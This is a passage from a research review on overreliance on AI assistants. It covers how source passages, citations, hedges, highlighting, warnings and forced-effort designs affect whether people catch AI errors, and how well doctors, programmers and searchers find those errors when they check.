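Irons and colleagues also separated the two simple entries (location and technology used) from the three complex ones that needed a list or a summary (threats to the animal, main finding and recommended actions). People judged the simple entries about equally well with any kind of support. On the complex entries, people with the whole document were more accurate than people with an AI explanation (p = 0.02). They were also more accurate than people with three passages, but not significantly (p = 0.08).

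AI explanations increased acceptance of complex answers much more than of simple ones. People who used the source passages, however, accepted fewer complex answers than people with the whole document. Three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary draws on, and readers who can't find support may reject a correct answer. Irons and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, so it needs confirmation.

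#### Limits of the comparison

The instructions required participants to judge every answer, and the researchers excluded and replaced those who repeatedly failed to open the support. The experiment therefore shows how support changes checking, but not whether people would check on their own.

The researchers told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, they had asked the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes argued against wrong answers anyway. An AI asked for an impartial verdict might mislead people less, so the results apply more directly to assistants that defend their own answers. Irons and colleagues add that professionals with a stake in the data may be harder to persuade than the study's participants.

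### Whether the source supports the claim

Links can make an answer easier to check only if the cited page contains the evidence. The pages linked in Kim and colleagues' study did, but links in ordinary use are less reliable. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models at the consulting firm PwC. Each model searched the web and wrote reports with citations. For the 11 commercial models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. For the three open models, that range was 24% to 51%.

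This pattern makes quick checks misleading. Someone who opens a link, sees that the page is on the right topic and closes it will nearly always be reassured, whether or not the page supports the claim. To check the claim itself, the user has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the answer.

Onweller and colleagues found that citations became less reliable when models could do more research. As the number of times two models could use their search tools rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% with GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% with Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. If the pattern holds for other models, long research reports, which take the most time to check, also have the least reliable citations.

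The method may make the models look worse than they are. An AI judge counted a claim as unsupported if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the matter uncertain, so an unsupported claim could still be true. The researchers also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered all the uncited sentences before it, though it may not have been meant to. Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research tool to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system reached 65% for citation quality.

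#### Citations in real conversations

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with controlled tests of the companies' models. In answers based on web searches, the citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the assistant and the setting. Many other claims were supported by a page cited elsewhere in the answer, or by one the assistant had found but not cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support on any page the researchers could examine. Invented links were rare, at 1% to 2%.

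A user who opens the nearest link will therefore often find no support for a claim that another page does support. This wastes time, may lead the user to reject a correct answer, and could teach people that opening links isn't worth the effort. Looking for support is still informative, because in ChatGPT's answers, claims backed by the citation next to them averaged 3.47 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 2.84 for claims with no support anywhere.

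How often a model cites sources is a much poorer guide to its accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models on news questions. GPT-5 included citations in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro included them in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. Across all six models, there was no clear link between citation rate and accuracy (p = 0.54), although six models are too few to rule one out.

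### Which display suits which task

For a single fact, such as a date, a place or a figure in a contract, the best display is probably a short passage copied from the source, with a link to the full document. Irons and colleagues' participants judged simple entries about as well with passages as with the whole article, and across all entries passages reduced the time they needed by about a quarter. With only a link, users have to search the page themselves, which can be tiring even for experts. In a survey of peer reviewers, *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), 96 of 203 said that checking the citations in scholarly papers took substantial mental effort.

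The passage should quote the source rather than summarize it with AI. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced citation mistakes through research systems in which several AI agents pass material to one another. When agents in two of the systems copied passages from a single document, only 4% to 6% of the passages were misleading or unclear out of context. When an agent in one system summarized several documents together, 62% of the sampled sentences contained a mistake, such as an unsupported claim or a missing citation. Giving the agent that wrote the final report the original passages, and telling it not to use uncited material, raised the share of properly supported claims by about 5 percentage points.

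To check a summary, a list of risks or a recommendation, users need the whole document, because the evidence may be spread across it and three paragraphs can omit some of it. Passages could still serve as starting points, each linked to its place in the text. Irons and colleagues suggest offering several kinds of support together but did not test a combination.

The layout of sources also seems to matter for writing that draws on many of them. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people wrote short essays on policy questions with an AI assistant. The sources appeared in a list that users had to expand, in cards that opened when they hovered over a citation, at the end of each answer, or in a side panel lined up with the text. Hover cards made it easy to look up a source without interrupting the writing. When answers contained many citations, people with the side panel scored higher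 than the others on an automated measure of critical thinking. But everyone had to cite at least four sources, and the scores measured the quality of the essays, not whether people caught errors. A side panel may help people who are already working with sources but not prompt others to look at them.

AI explanations suit tasks where the aim is to understand an answer and errors are rare and easy to correct. When the user's job is to catch errors, it would be safer to show the source first and hide the explanation until the user has made a judgment. The results for explanations suggest this order, although neither Kim and colleagues nor Irons and colleagues tested it.

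## Uncertainty displays, warnings and designs that slow the user down

Designers can slow users down before they accept an answer, for example by hiding an explanation until the user has made a judgment. They can also hedge the answer with words such as "I'm not sure", highlight its doubtful parts or display a warning. Most of these designs aim to make users doubt something, but what they aim to cast doubt on differs.

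| Design | What the user sees | What it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in words | A hedge at the start of an answer | Doubt about that answer |
| Highlighting | Color on words or numbers the model gave a low probability | Doubt about one detail, and where to check |
| General warning | The same notice with every answer | Doubt about the assistant as a whole |
| Specific warning | A description of where the assistant tends to fail | Doubt about answers of that kind |
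| Forced effort | A delay, a missing conclusion or a request to answer first | Thought given to the answer before accepting it |

Uncertainty displays, warnings and designs that slow the user down can all reduce overreliance just by making people more suspicious of AI answers in general. To help people tell right answers from wrong ones, a display has to appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones, or prompt checks that reveal which answers are wrong. A notice on every answer can't single out the wrong ones, so it helps only if people respond by looking more closely.

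### Where a confidence score comes from

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculate a probability for every possible next token. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used these probabilities to measure a model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to 1. For trivia questions, they had the model produce a short answer, asked it whether that answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence. Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage is simpler, but Steyvers and colleagues cite research that found this less accurate.

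A score is well calibrated if answers with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate

calibration error = average gap between a group's confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by the group's size

Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not help users decide which answers to check. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer has no calibration error, but its scores don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A result of 0.5 means the scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing, and 1 means they do so perfectly.

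The three models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right scored about 0.59 to 0.60. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, these results correspond to a d′ of about 1.0 for the models and 0.3 for the readers. The models' internal scores thus contained information about errors that readers couldn't get from the text. All three models are now old, so the gap may be different for current ones.

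The scores can also mislead. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, note that a token's probability reflects uncertainty about the next word rather than about the meaning. If "begins" and "starts" would fit a sentence equally well, each gets a fairly low probability even though the fact is not in doubt. A widespread misconception can get a high probability. Ibrahim and colleagues consider reliable confidence estimates harder to obtain for language models than for earlier predictive systems.

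Suppose 100 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are wrong, and a display flags 60 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. A user who checks only the flagged answers checks 150 answers, 60 of which are wrong. If the display flagged 150 answers at random, only about 15 of them would be wrong. A user who previously checked 30% of all answers would have checked about 30 wrong ones, so random flags would leave this user worse off if the user assumed that unflagged answers were safe.

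### Uncertainty in words

People respond strongly to hedges, and small differences in wording matter. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% with "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" may be partly chance. The gap between 4% and 96% is too large to be explained that way.

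*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, tested hedges on people who were free to check the AI's answers. The researchers gave 404 participants eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The other three also saw answers with links from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. In one of these groups, half of the answers contained first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half contained impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The last group saw no hedges.

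People who saw first-person hedges in the AI's answers got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for people who saw the answers without hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges got 67.9% right, a smaller improvement that could be due to chance. People without the AI did best, at 74.2%, and took less time. Almost all of them searched the internet, while most people with the AI did not.

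The researchers added hedges regardless of whether the answer was right, so participants could not use the hedges to find errors. The table compares answers with and without a hedge within the same groups.

| Answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.3 |
| First-person group, with hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.3 |
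| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.2 |
| Impersonal group, with hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.9 |

Hedges made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but also less likely to accept right ones. They did not improve people's ability to tell the two apart, as measured by d′ values calculated from these acceptance rates. If an assistant hedged at random and people responded at these rates, first-person hedges would raise overall accuracy only if the assistant was wrong more than about 26% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 43%.

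The comparison between groups is more encouraging. The group that saw no hedges accepted 88.5% of right answers and 67.0% of wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.8. The first-person group had a higher d′ even on answers without a hedge, perhaps because seeing some hedges made people more careful throughout. However, this comparison combines estimates from different statistical models, and Kim and colleagues describe their analysis of right and wrong answers as exploratory.

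The hedges seemed to prompt some checking. In the first-person group, participants reported using their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. But source use did not differ significantly between the groups that had the AI. Some participants read the hedges in ways that would not lead them to check, for example as an attempt to avoid liability or to seem more human.

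#### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Hedges should be more useful if they appear mainly on doubtful answers. To test this, Steyvers and colleagues had models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They showed these to 179 participants, at first without matching the wording to the model's real confidence. Participants trusted the answers less when the wording was less certain. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

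The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal score, with "not sure" for low scores and "sure" for high ones. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using existing ratings, so nobody in the experiment used an assistant whose wording always matched its scores. People might rely on the hedges more once they learned they were informative.

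Participants were better at judging the model's answers when the wording matched its confidence, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most knew little about the subjects. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right in 39% of those cases. They had some idea of which answers were doubtful but no good way to find better ones. An employee with access to the relevant documents could make better use of the same wording.

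### Highlighted words and numbers

A highlight can show users which part of an answer to check, unlike a hedge at the start, which usually doesn't. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between two cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space relative to its length. Participants could look up the measurements with a search tool built on a language model.

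In the first experiment, the tool tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Only 47% of people using it chose correctly on that question, compared with 93% of people using an ordinary search engine. Nobody who received the wrong figure looked it up again, although it was strangely small for a large car.

The second experiment had 120 participants and added color to the measurements. One group saw a number in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, a second group also saw more probable numbers in green, and a third saw no color. On the question where the tool tended to err, 26% chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red only, and 58% with red and green. Accuracy on the two easier questions was high in all three groups, so there was no sign that highlighting led people to reject good information.

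With only two cars to choose from, people who guessed would have been right about half the time. Highlighting therefore undid most of the harm, but accuracy stayed far below the 93% that people reached with ordinary search in the first experiment. The two experiments used different models, however.

Records of follow-up searches give rare direct evidence on checking. Among people whose first query asked for the full comparison, 5 of 24 with highlighting made a meaningful follow-up search on an easier question, and 15 of 31 did on the difficult one, where the answer contained an error. Without highlighting, 2 of 19 did so on each question. Highlighting led people to check more often where there was an error, which is better than checking more often everywhere, but about half of the people who had it still didn't follow up on the difficult question.

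Conditions in this experiment were nearly ideal for highlighting. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for every search except the first one on the difficult question, so that its errors would usually coincide with low confidence. A second search with the same tool then returned the right figure. At work, an assistant may assign high confidence to a wrong answer and repeat it when asked again.

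#### Highlighting without a second source

Bo and colleagues tested highlighting and two other designs on harder material. They recruited 400 people for two logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and two questions about the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the reasoning questions was right half the time.

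Some participants saw plain advice and others saw one of three modified versions. The highlighted version showed words with a probability below about 61% in pink and those below about 37% in red. Another version ended with a reminder to verify the information, and a third implied the answer without stating it. The table includes only reasoning questions where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

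| Advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.3 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.7 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.4 |
| Answer implied | 58% | 37% | 0.5 |

Highlighting reduced overreliance (p = 0.01). Acceptance of correct advice fell by nearly as much, though that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.1). On the jar questions, people with highlighting were less likely to adopt the suggested number in full, even when it was better than their own estimate (30% did, compared with 47% of those with plain advice). Here, highlighting seems to have made people more suspicious but hardly any better at telling good advice from bad.

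The two experiments had different results on whether highlighting helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, probably because the tasks differed. The car shoppers saw a few numbers highlighted, usually including the wrong one, and could search again. Bo and colleagues' participants saw highlighted words scattered through an argument. They also had no source to consult, because the researchers had chosen questions that a search engine couldn't easily answer.

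### General warnings

The reminder to verify gave the best result in the table, although it was the simplest of the three designs and used the same wording on every answer. It reduced acceptance of wrong advice without reducing acceptance of right advice. Bo and colleagues compared the designs by dividing the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. This ratio rose from 1.17 with plain advice to 1.62 with the reminder (p = 0.04).

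The evidence is weak, however. The researchers compared this ratio with the plain version's 12 times, across three designs, two kinds of question and several definitions of following advice, and only this comparison had a p-value below 0.05. If none of the designs had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 46% chance of at least one such result. The reminder did not clearly improve the ratio on the jar questions.

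A randomized trial of the notice that ChatGPT displays found no effect. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) asked 186 fourth-year medical students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three cases. The students then read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other diagnosis. Some also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the notice and 15.3% without it.

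That result is less decisive than the title suggests. The 95% confidence interval runs from less than half the odds of changing a diagnosis to about 2.6 times the odds, so the trial can't rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. The students also gave the advice little weight to begin with, so a warning could do little to reduce their reliance on it. Because each case fitted both diagnoses, changing a diagnosis was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, so the trial tested only whether the warning made students less willing to follow the AI, not whether it helped them recognize bad advice.

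Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those with the notice explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of those without it. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), but the notice may have prompted some thought without changing the decision.

#### Distrust of AI and belief in specific claims

People can come to trust AI less in general and still believe what they read in a particular AI text. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested this in two experiments with a total of 1,223 members of the public. In the first, most participants read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, in favor of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. They then rated their agreement with seven statements about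 it and their trust in AI-generated information.

Before reading an article, some participants read a 174-word passage explaining that AI can reproduce human biases and make false claims. Others saw ChatGPT's standard notice after the article. The passage reduced trust in AI, but it did not significantly reduce the article's influence on people's views. The notice had no significant effect on either.

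Neither warning identified anything wrong with the article's claims, so readers who distrusted the article could not tell from the warning which claims to reject. In the second experiment, the researchers added a correction that identified the misleading claims, and this reduced the article's influence. Only the correction and the advance warning together removed it completely.

A later experiment found that warnings could have some effect on a specific belief. *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* describes 400 participants, some of whom read a misleading AI-generated article about nanoparticles in sunscreen. An explanation of how AI can mislead reduced both trust in AI and the article's influence. Adding an educational activity reduced both further, but the article still had some influence. People may hold firmer views about taxes than about nanoparticles, which may explain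 part of the difference between the studies.

None of these participants had to check an article as part of a job, and the experiments measured what they believed afterwards, not whether they looked for another source. Even so, the results give employers reason to doubt that making staff more wary of AI will keep them from believing a particular false claim.

#### Why organizations use them anyway

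A general warning is easy to add, and some organizations may hope it limits their liability, but Blanchard and colleagues think it offers limited protection. They cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on its website.

Warnings have become rarer in AI responses about medicine. eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study of how AI models released from 2022 to 2025 responded to 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images. About 1% of the 2025 responses included a warning that the AI was not qualified to give medical guidance. The study did not count advice to see a doctor as a warning.

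### Warnings about particular weaknesses

A warning can instead describe where an assistant tends to fail. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 contain calculations and are wrong 30% of the time, while the other 800 are wrong 3% of the time. There are then 84 wrong answers, 60 of them in the calculations. A user with time to check 200 answers would check about 17 of the wrong ones if they picked at random, and 60 if a warning led them to check every calculation.

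The main evidence for warnings about where an AI system tends to fail comes from a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues. According to a review by Blanchard and colleagues, participants who read descriptions of these failures became better at detecting the system's errors and relied on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. The descriptions therefore helped people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, rather than just making them more suspicious. Blanchard and colleagues nevertheless call the evidence for such warnings limited.

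A specific warning helps only while it is accurate. If a new version of the tool calculates correctly but starts to misquote contracts, users who follow the old warning would check the wrong answers. Users may also assume that anything the warning doesn't mention is safe. In the example, the user who checks only calculations would miss all 24 other errors. To keep such a warning accurate, an employer would have to test each new version on the kinds of work its staff do.

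### Designs that force some effort

Designs that researchers call cognitive forcing functions are meant to make people think before they accept an answer. They may delay the answer, withhold the recommendation or have users decide for themselves first. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs with people who made nutrition decisions with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Bo and colleagues say that delaying answers and removing direct recommendations were effective in earlier research on AI-assisted decisions.

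Ibrahim and colleagues cite a finding by Buçinca and colleagues that people who enjoy effortful thinking less (those with a low "need for cognition") are more likely to overrely on AI. A design that depends on users' willingness to think may therefore help least the people who rely on AI too much.

#### Leaving out the conclusion

The implied-answer design in Bo and colleagues' experiment forced people to work out what the AI was recommending. On the reasoning questions, it reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 56% to 37% (p = 0.002). Acceptance of right advice fell by less, and that drop could be due to chance. People may have become slightly better at telling right advice from wrong, but the evidence for that was weak (p = 0.09 for the ratio).

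On the jar questions, the researchers removed the last step of the calculation, so participants had to do the arithmetic to learn the AI's estimate. People moved toward unhelpful estimates 57% of the time, compared with 85% when they saw the number, but they also moved toward helpful estimates less often (67%, compared with 91%). In both conditions, d′, which measures how well people distinguished helpful from unhelpful estimates, was about 0.3. When the researchers counted only moves of more than half the distance to the AI's estimate, people followed helpful and unhelpful estimates equally often (45%).

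Bo and colleagues suggest that some participants decided that finding out the AI's answer wasn't worth the effort. That fits the cost-benefit formula for checking. The design was meant to make people examine the advice, but it also made using the advice at all more work, and people could avoid that work by ignoring the advice.

#### Answering first

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice gives them something to compare it with. Bo and colleagues had all their participants do this, including those who saw plain advice, so their experiment can't measure how much answering first helped. They argue that showing the advice together with the question can produce artificially high overreliance, because participants have less reason to engage with the task.

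The medical students in the warning trial also chose a diagnosis before they saw the AI's argument. On average, they moved only 15% of the way toward the AI's answer, compared with about 30% in an earlier analysis that pooled many studies of advice. Committing to an answer may have made them harder to persuade. In other cases, where the AI was right, the same resistance would mean relying on the AI too little.

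At work, writing a full draft first would use up much of the time an assistant saves. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Ashktorab and colleagues that tested forced effort in a task closer to office work. Participants used an AI assistant to produce material based on source documents, and some of the AI's text contained invented content. The designs required participants to formulate an answer, read first or highlight. The researchers recorded whether people copied, added to, edited or corrected the AI's text, which shows more about reliance on a written answer than recording only whether they accepted or rejected it.

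### Dislike and habituation

Designs that interrupt people or cast doubt on the AI often make it less popular. In the medical-question experiment, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale) than those who saw no hedges (3.25) or impersonal ones (3.36). Impersonal hedges were easier to accept but had a weaker effect on accuracy.

Bo and colleagues found that all three modifications made the advice seem less helpful. Highlighting also made it seem less accurate and gave people less confidence. The reminder to verify took little extra time. Relative to the time they spent on their own first estimate, people who had to finish the AI's calculation on the jar questions spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw it in plain form.

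Users do not always dislike these designs. The car shoppers rated the search tool slightly lower with highlighting, but the difference was not significant. Ratings are also a poor guide to whether a design protects people. In the first car experiment, participants who used the AI tool rated its results as reliable as those of ordinary search and enjoyed the experience far more (4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.10). But about half of them chose the wrong car on the last question.

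Popularity still matters because workers can switch tools, and many already use free public ones. If an employer adds delays and warnings to its own assistant, some staff may take their questions to tools whose design it doesn't control.

People may also stop noticing a warning they see often, an effect known as alarm fatigue. If an assistant is wrong 2% of the time and shows a notice with every answer, a worker who reads 50 answers a day would see, on average, one notice on a wrong answer and 49 on right ones. Anthropic describes a similar problem with people who approve an AI agent's actions one by one.

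The experiments were too short to measure whether these effects last with repeated use. Bo and colleagues' participants answered four questions in about ten minutes, the medical students judged three cases, and the car shoppers in the highlighting experiment made three choices. Bo and colleagues expect that an unchanging reminder may lose its effect over time and work best for new or occasional users. They suggest varying the wording or showing the reminder only when errors are particularly likely.

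Habituation could be one reason their reminder seemed to help while ChatGPT's standard notice did not. Many of the medical students had probably seen that notice before the trial. Kıyak and colleagues suggest instead that the students already gave ChatGPT so little credibility that a warning could hardly lower it further. A trial that followed the same users for several months and recorded when they checked answers would help distinguish between these explanations.

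## Whether a check finds the error

A reminder may get people to check an answer, but the check protects them only if it finds the error. In the cost-benefit formula, d is the chance that it does. Few researchers have measured d for professionals doing realistic work. Most figures combine people who checked and missed the error with people who never checked.

### Professionals and planted errors

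In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to answer 18 messages from patients, starting from AI-written drafts. Four drafts contained harmful omissions or factual errors that mattered to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of the doctors failed to correct each flawed draft, and that only one doctor corrected all four.

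The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without any edits, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. They missed the errors in about 67% of the flawed drafts, so in roughly a quarter of cases they edited the draft but left the error in. An employer who treated edits as proof of review would have counted those drafts as checked.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had more reason to be wary because they had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT as well as their usual resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. About 70% of participants in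 both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors who received some wrong suggestions ranked the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for doctors who received none. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the first group was right on about 62% of the cases with wrong suggestions.

An older kind of AI misled radiologists more often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

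| Participants | Errors planted in | Flawed cases they got wrong | Reason to expect errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors editing messages | 4 of 18 drafts | 67% | Apparently little, since 90% called the drafts trustworthy |
| Doctors making diagnoses | 3 of 6 cases | About 38% (estimated) | 20 hours of training on AI |
| Very experienced radiologists | 12 of 50 images | 55% | Little, since the first ten suggestions were correct |
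| Inexperienced radiologists | 12 of 50 images | 80% | Little, since the first ten suggestions were correct |

Training may explain why the doctors making diagnoses did best, but their task also differed. They had about 12 minutes per case to reach a diagnosis, while the doctors editing messages started from a finished text. Some of the 38% would have gone wrong even without misleading advice. The trial had no group working without AI, so the gap between its two groups includes both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

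In their 2023 field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants some tasks that AI could do well and others beyond its abilities. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the study did not measure verification, so it can't show how often the consultants' checks found errors.

Research on programmers covers how they review AI-written code more than how many errors they find. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files with planted faults. The researchers labeled some passages as AI-generated, although people had written all of the code. Participants looked at the labeled passages longer, by up to 60% when the code was complex. But their eyes moved across the code in steps of about the same length, which suggests that they read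 it no more closely. The researchers chose not to count the faults participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped them find more.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people about programming with AI, and 99.1% said they had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. The question didn't measure how often this happened, and neither did the Melbourne survey's question about ever skipping a check.

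### Reading, searching and opening the source

Checking methods differ in what they compare the answer with, so they can find different errors. Researchers have tested these methods on different tasks, so their success rates can't be ranked directly.

| Method | Second source | Errors likely to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Reading for plausibility | The reader's own knowledge | Anything the reader doesn't know |
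| Searching the web | Pages other people have published | Widespread misconceptions |
| Opening the original document | The evidence behind the answer | Details the reader overlooks, or mistakes in the document |
| Recalculating or testing | A fresh result | Wrong inputs, or situations the test leaves out |
| Asking the same model again | Another answer from the same training | Errors the model makes consistently |
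| Asking a different model | An answer from partly similar training | Errors both models make |

Reading is the check that takes the least effort. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, people who said they read AI code more carefully also reported accepting buggy code less often (a correlation of −0.53). Both answers relied on memory, so people who see themselves as careful may also have forgotten some of the bugs they accepted. Only 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line before running the code.

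Searching the web brings in outside evidence, which can also be wrong. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which members of the US public judged whether popular news articles were true. Professional fact-checkers determined the correct answers. In the first experiment, with 3,006 participants, the researchers encouraged a random half to search online before judging. This raised the share of ratings that called a false article true from about 30% to 36%.

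In the second experiment, people judged whether an article was true, searched, and judged it again. After searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly called a false article false changed their rating to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their rating to false. The effect was about as large when people searched three to six months after publication, by which time fact-checks and better reporting should have been easier to find.

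The fifth experiment recorded participants' Google results with a browser extension. The increase in belief occurred mainly among people whose searches returned lower-quality pages. Aslett and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", topics on which search engines have little reliable material to return. Unreliable sites often reuse one another's stories, so a reader may find several pages that agree because they share a source. Some publishers also use distinctive phrases, and searching for those phrases returns more of the same material.

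Searching doesn't always have this effect. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that 104 people found misleading videos less credible after an internet search, and the average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. These people doubted the videos before they searched.

A web search is a better check on an AI assistant's isolated slips than on mistakes that many people have already published. If an assistant misreads one car's cargo space, most web pages will give the right figure. But if it repeats a popular misconception, a search may turn up pages that agree with it, as probably happened in Yazan and colleagues' trivia experiment.

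Opening the original document avoids this problem when the answer is supposed to reflect it, but the reader still has to find the right passage and understand it. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who could open the whole article still accepted about a quarter of the wrong entries, and the radiologists still made errors with the mammogram in front of them.

Review can work much better than that. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words may be easier to notice than a fluent but false sentence. A clinician who was at the appointment can also compare the note with what the patient said, which doesn't depend on the software.

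### Recalculating and testing

A user who adds up a column again will catch an addition error, however convincing the text around it is, because the new total doesn't depend on the assistant's reasoning. But the user is adding the same figures, so if the assistant copied one from the wrong year, the two totals will match even though both are wrong.

Software tests have a similar weakness, because they cover only the situations their writers thought of. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined AI agents' fixes for real software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Of 14,446 fixes that passed the benchmark's tests, 2,682 (18.6%) failed a stronger set of tests. People had screened the original tests for fairness, so careless testing alone does not explain these failures. Some of the stronger tests may demand more than the original problem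 required, in which case the true share of faulty fixes would be lower.

Many programmers rely on weaker tests than these. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 73.3% of respondents said they run AI code and look at the output, but only 26.7% said they use unit tests, which check small parts of a program automatically. Running a program once with ordinary data won't reveal a fault that appears only with an empty file or a date in a leap year.

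### Asking an AI model again

Some users ask the assistant the same question again and trust the answer more if it stays the same. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this with 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, collected by 53 people in a graduate course who asked each question 50 times. One set contained very hard science questions with four options, and on most of them GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. Those consistent answers were wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% for its most common answers across the whole set, so a consistent answer was only slightly more likely to be right.

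GPT-4.1 is an old model, and repeating a question was more informative with some other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 48 of these questions consistently and got 20% of them wrong, compared with 37% overall. Consistency would still be a poor basis for trusting an answer. Ding's study used a separate query for each answer. A user who instead writes "Are you sure?" in the same chat probably gets a weaker check, because the model's reply can build on its first answer.

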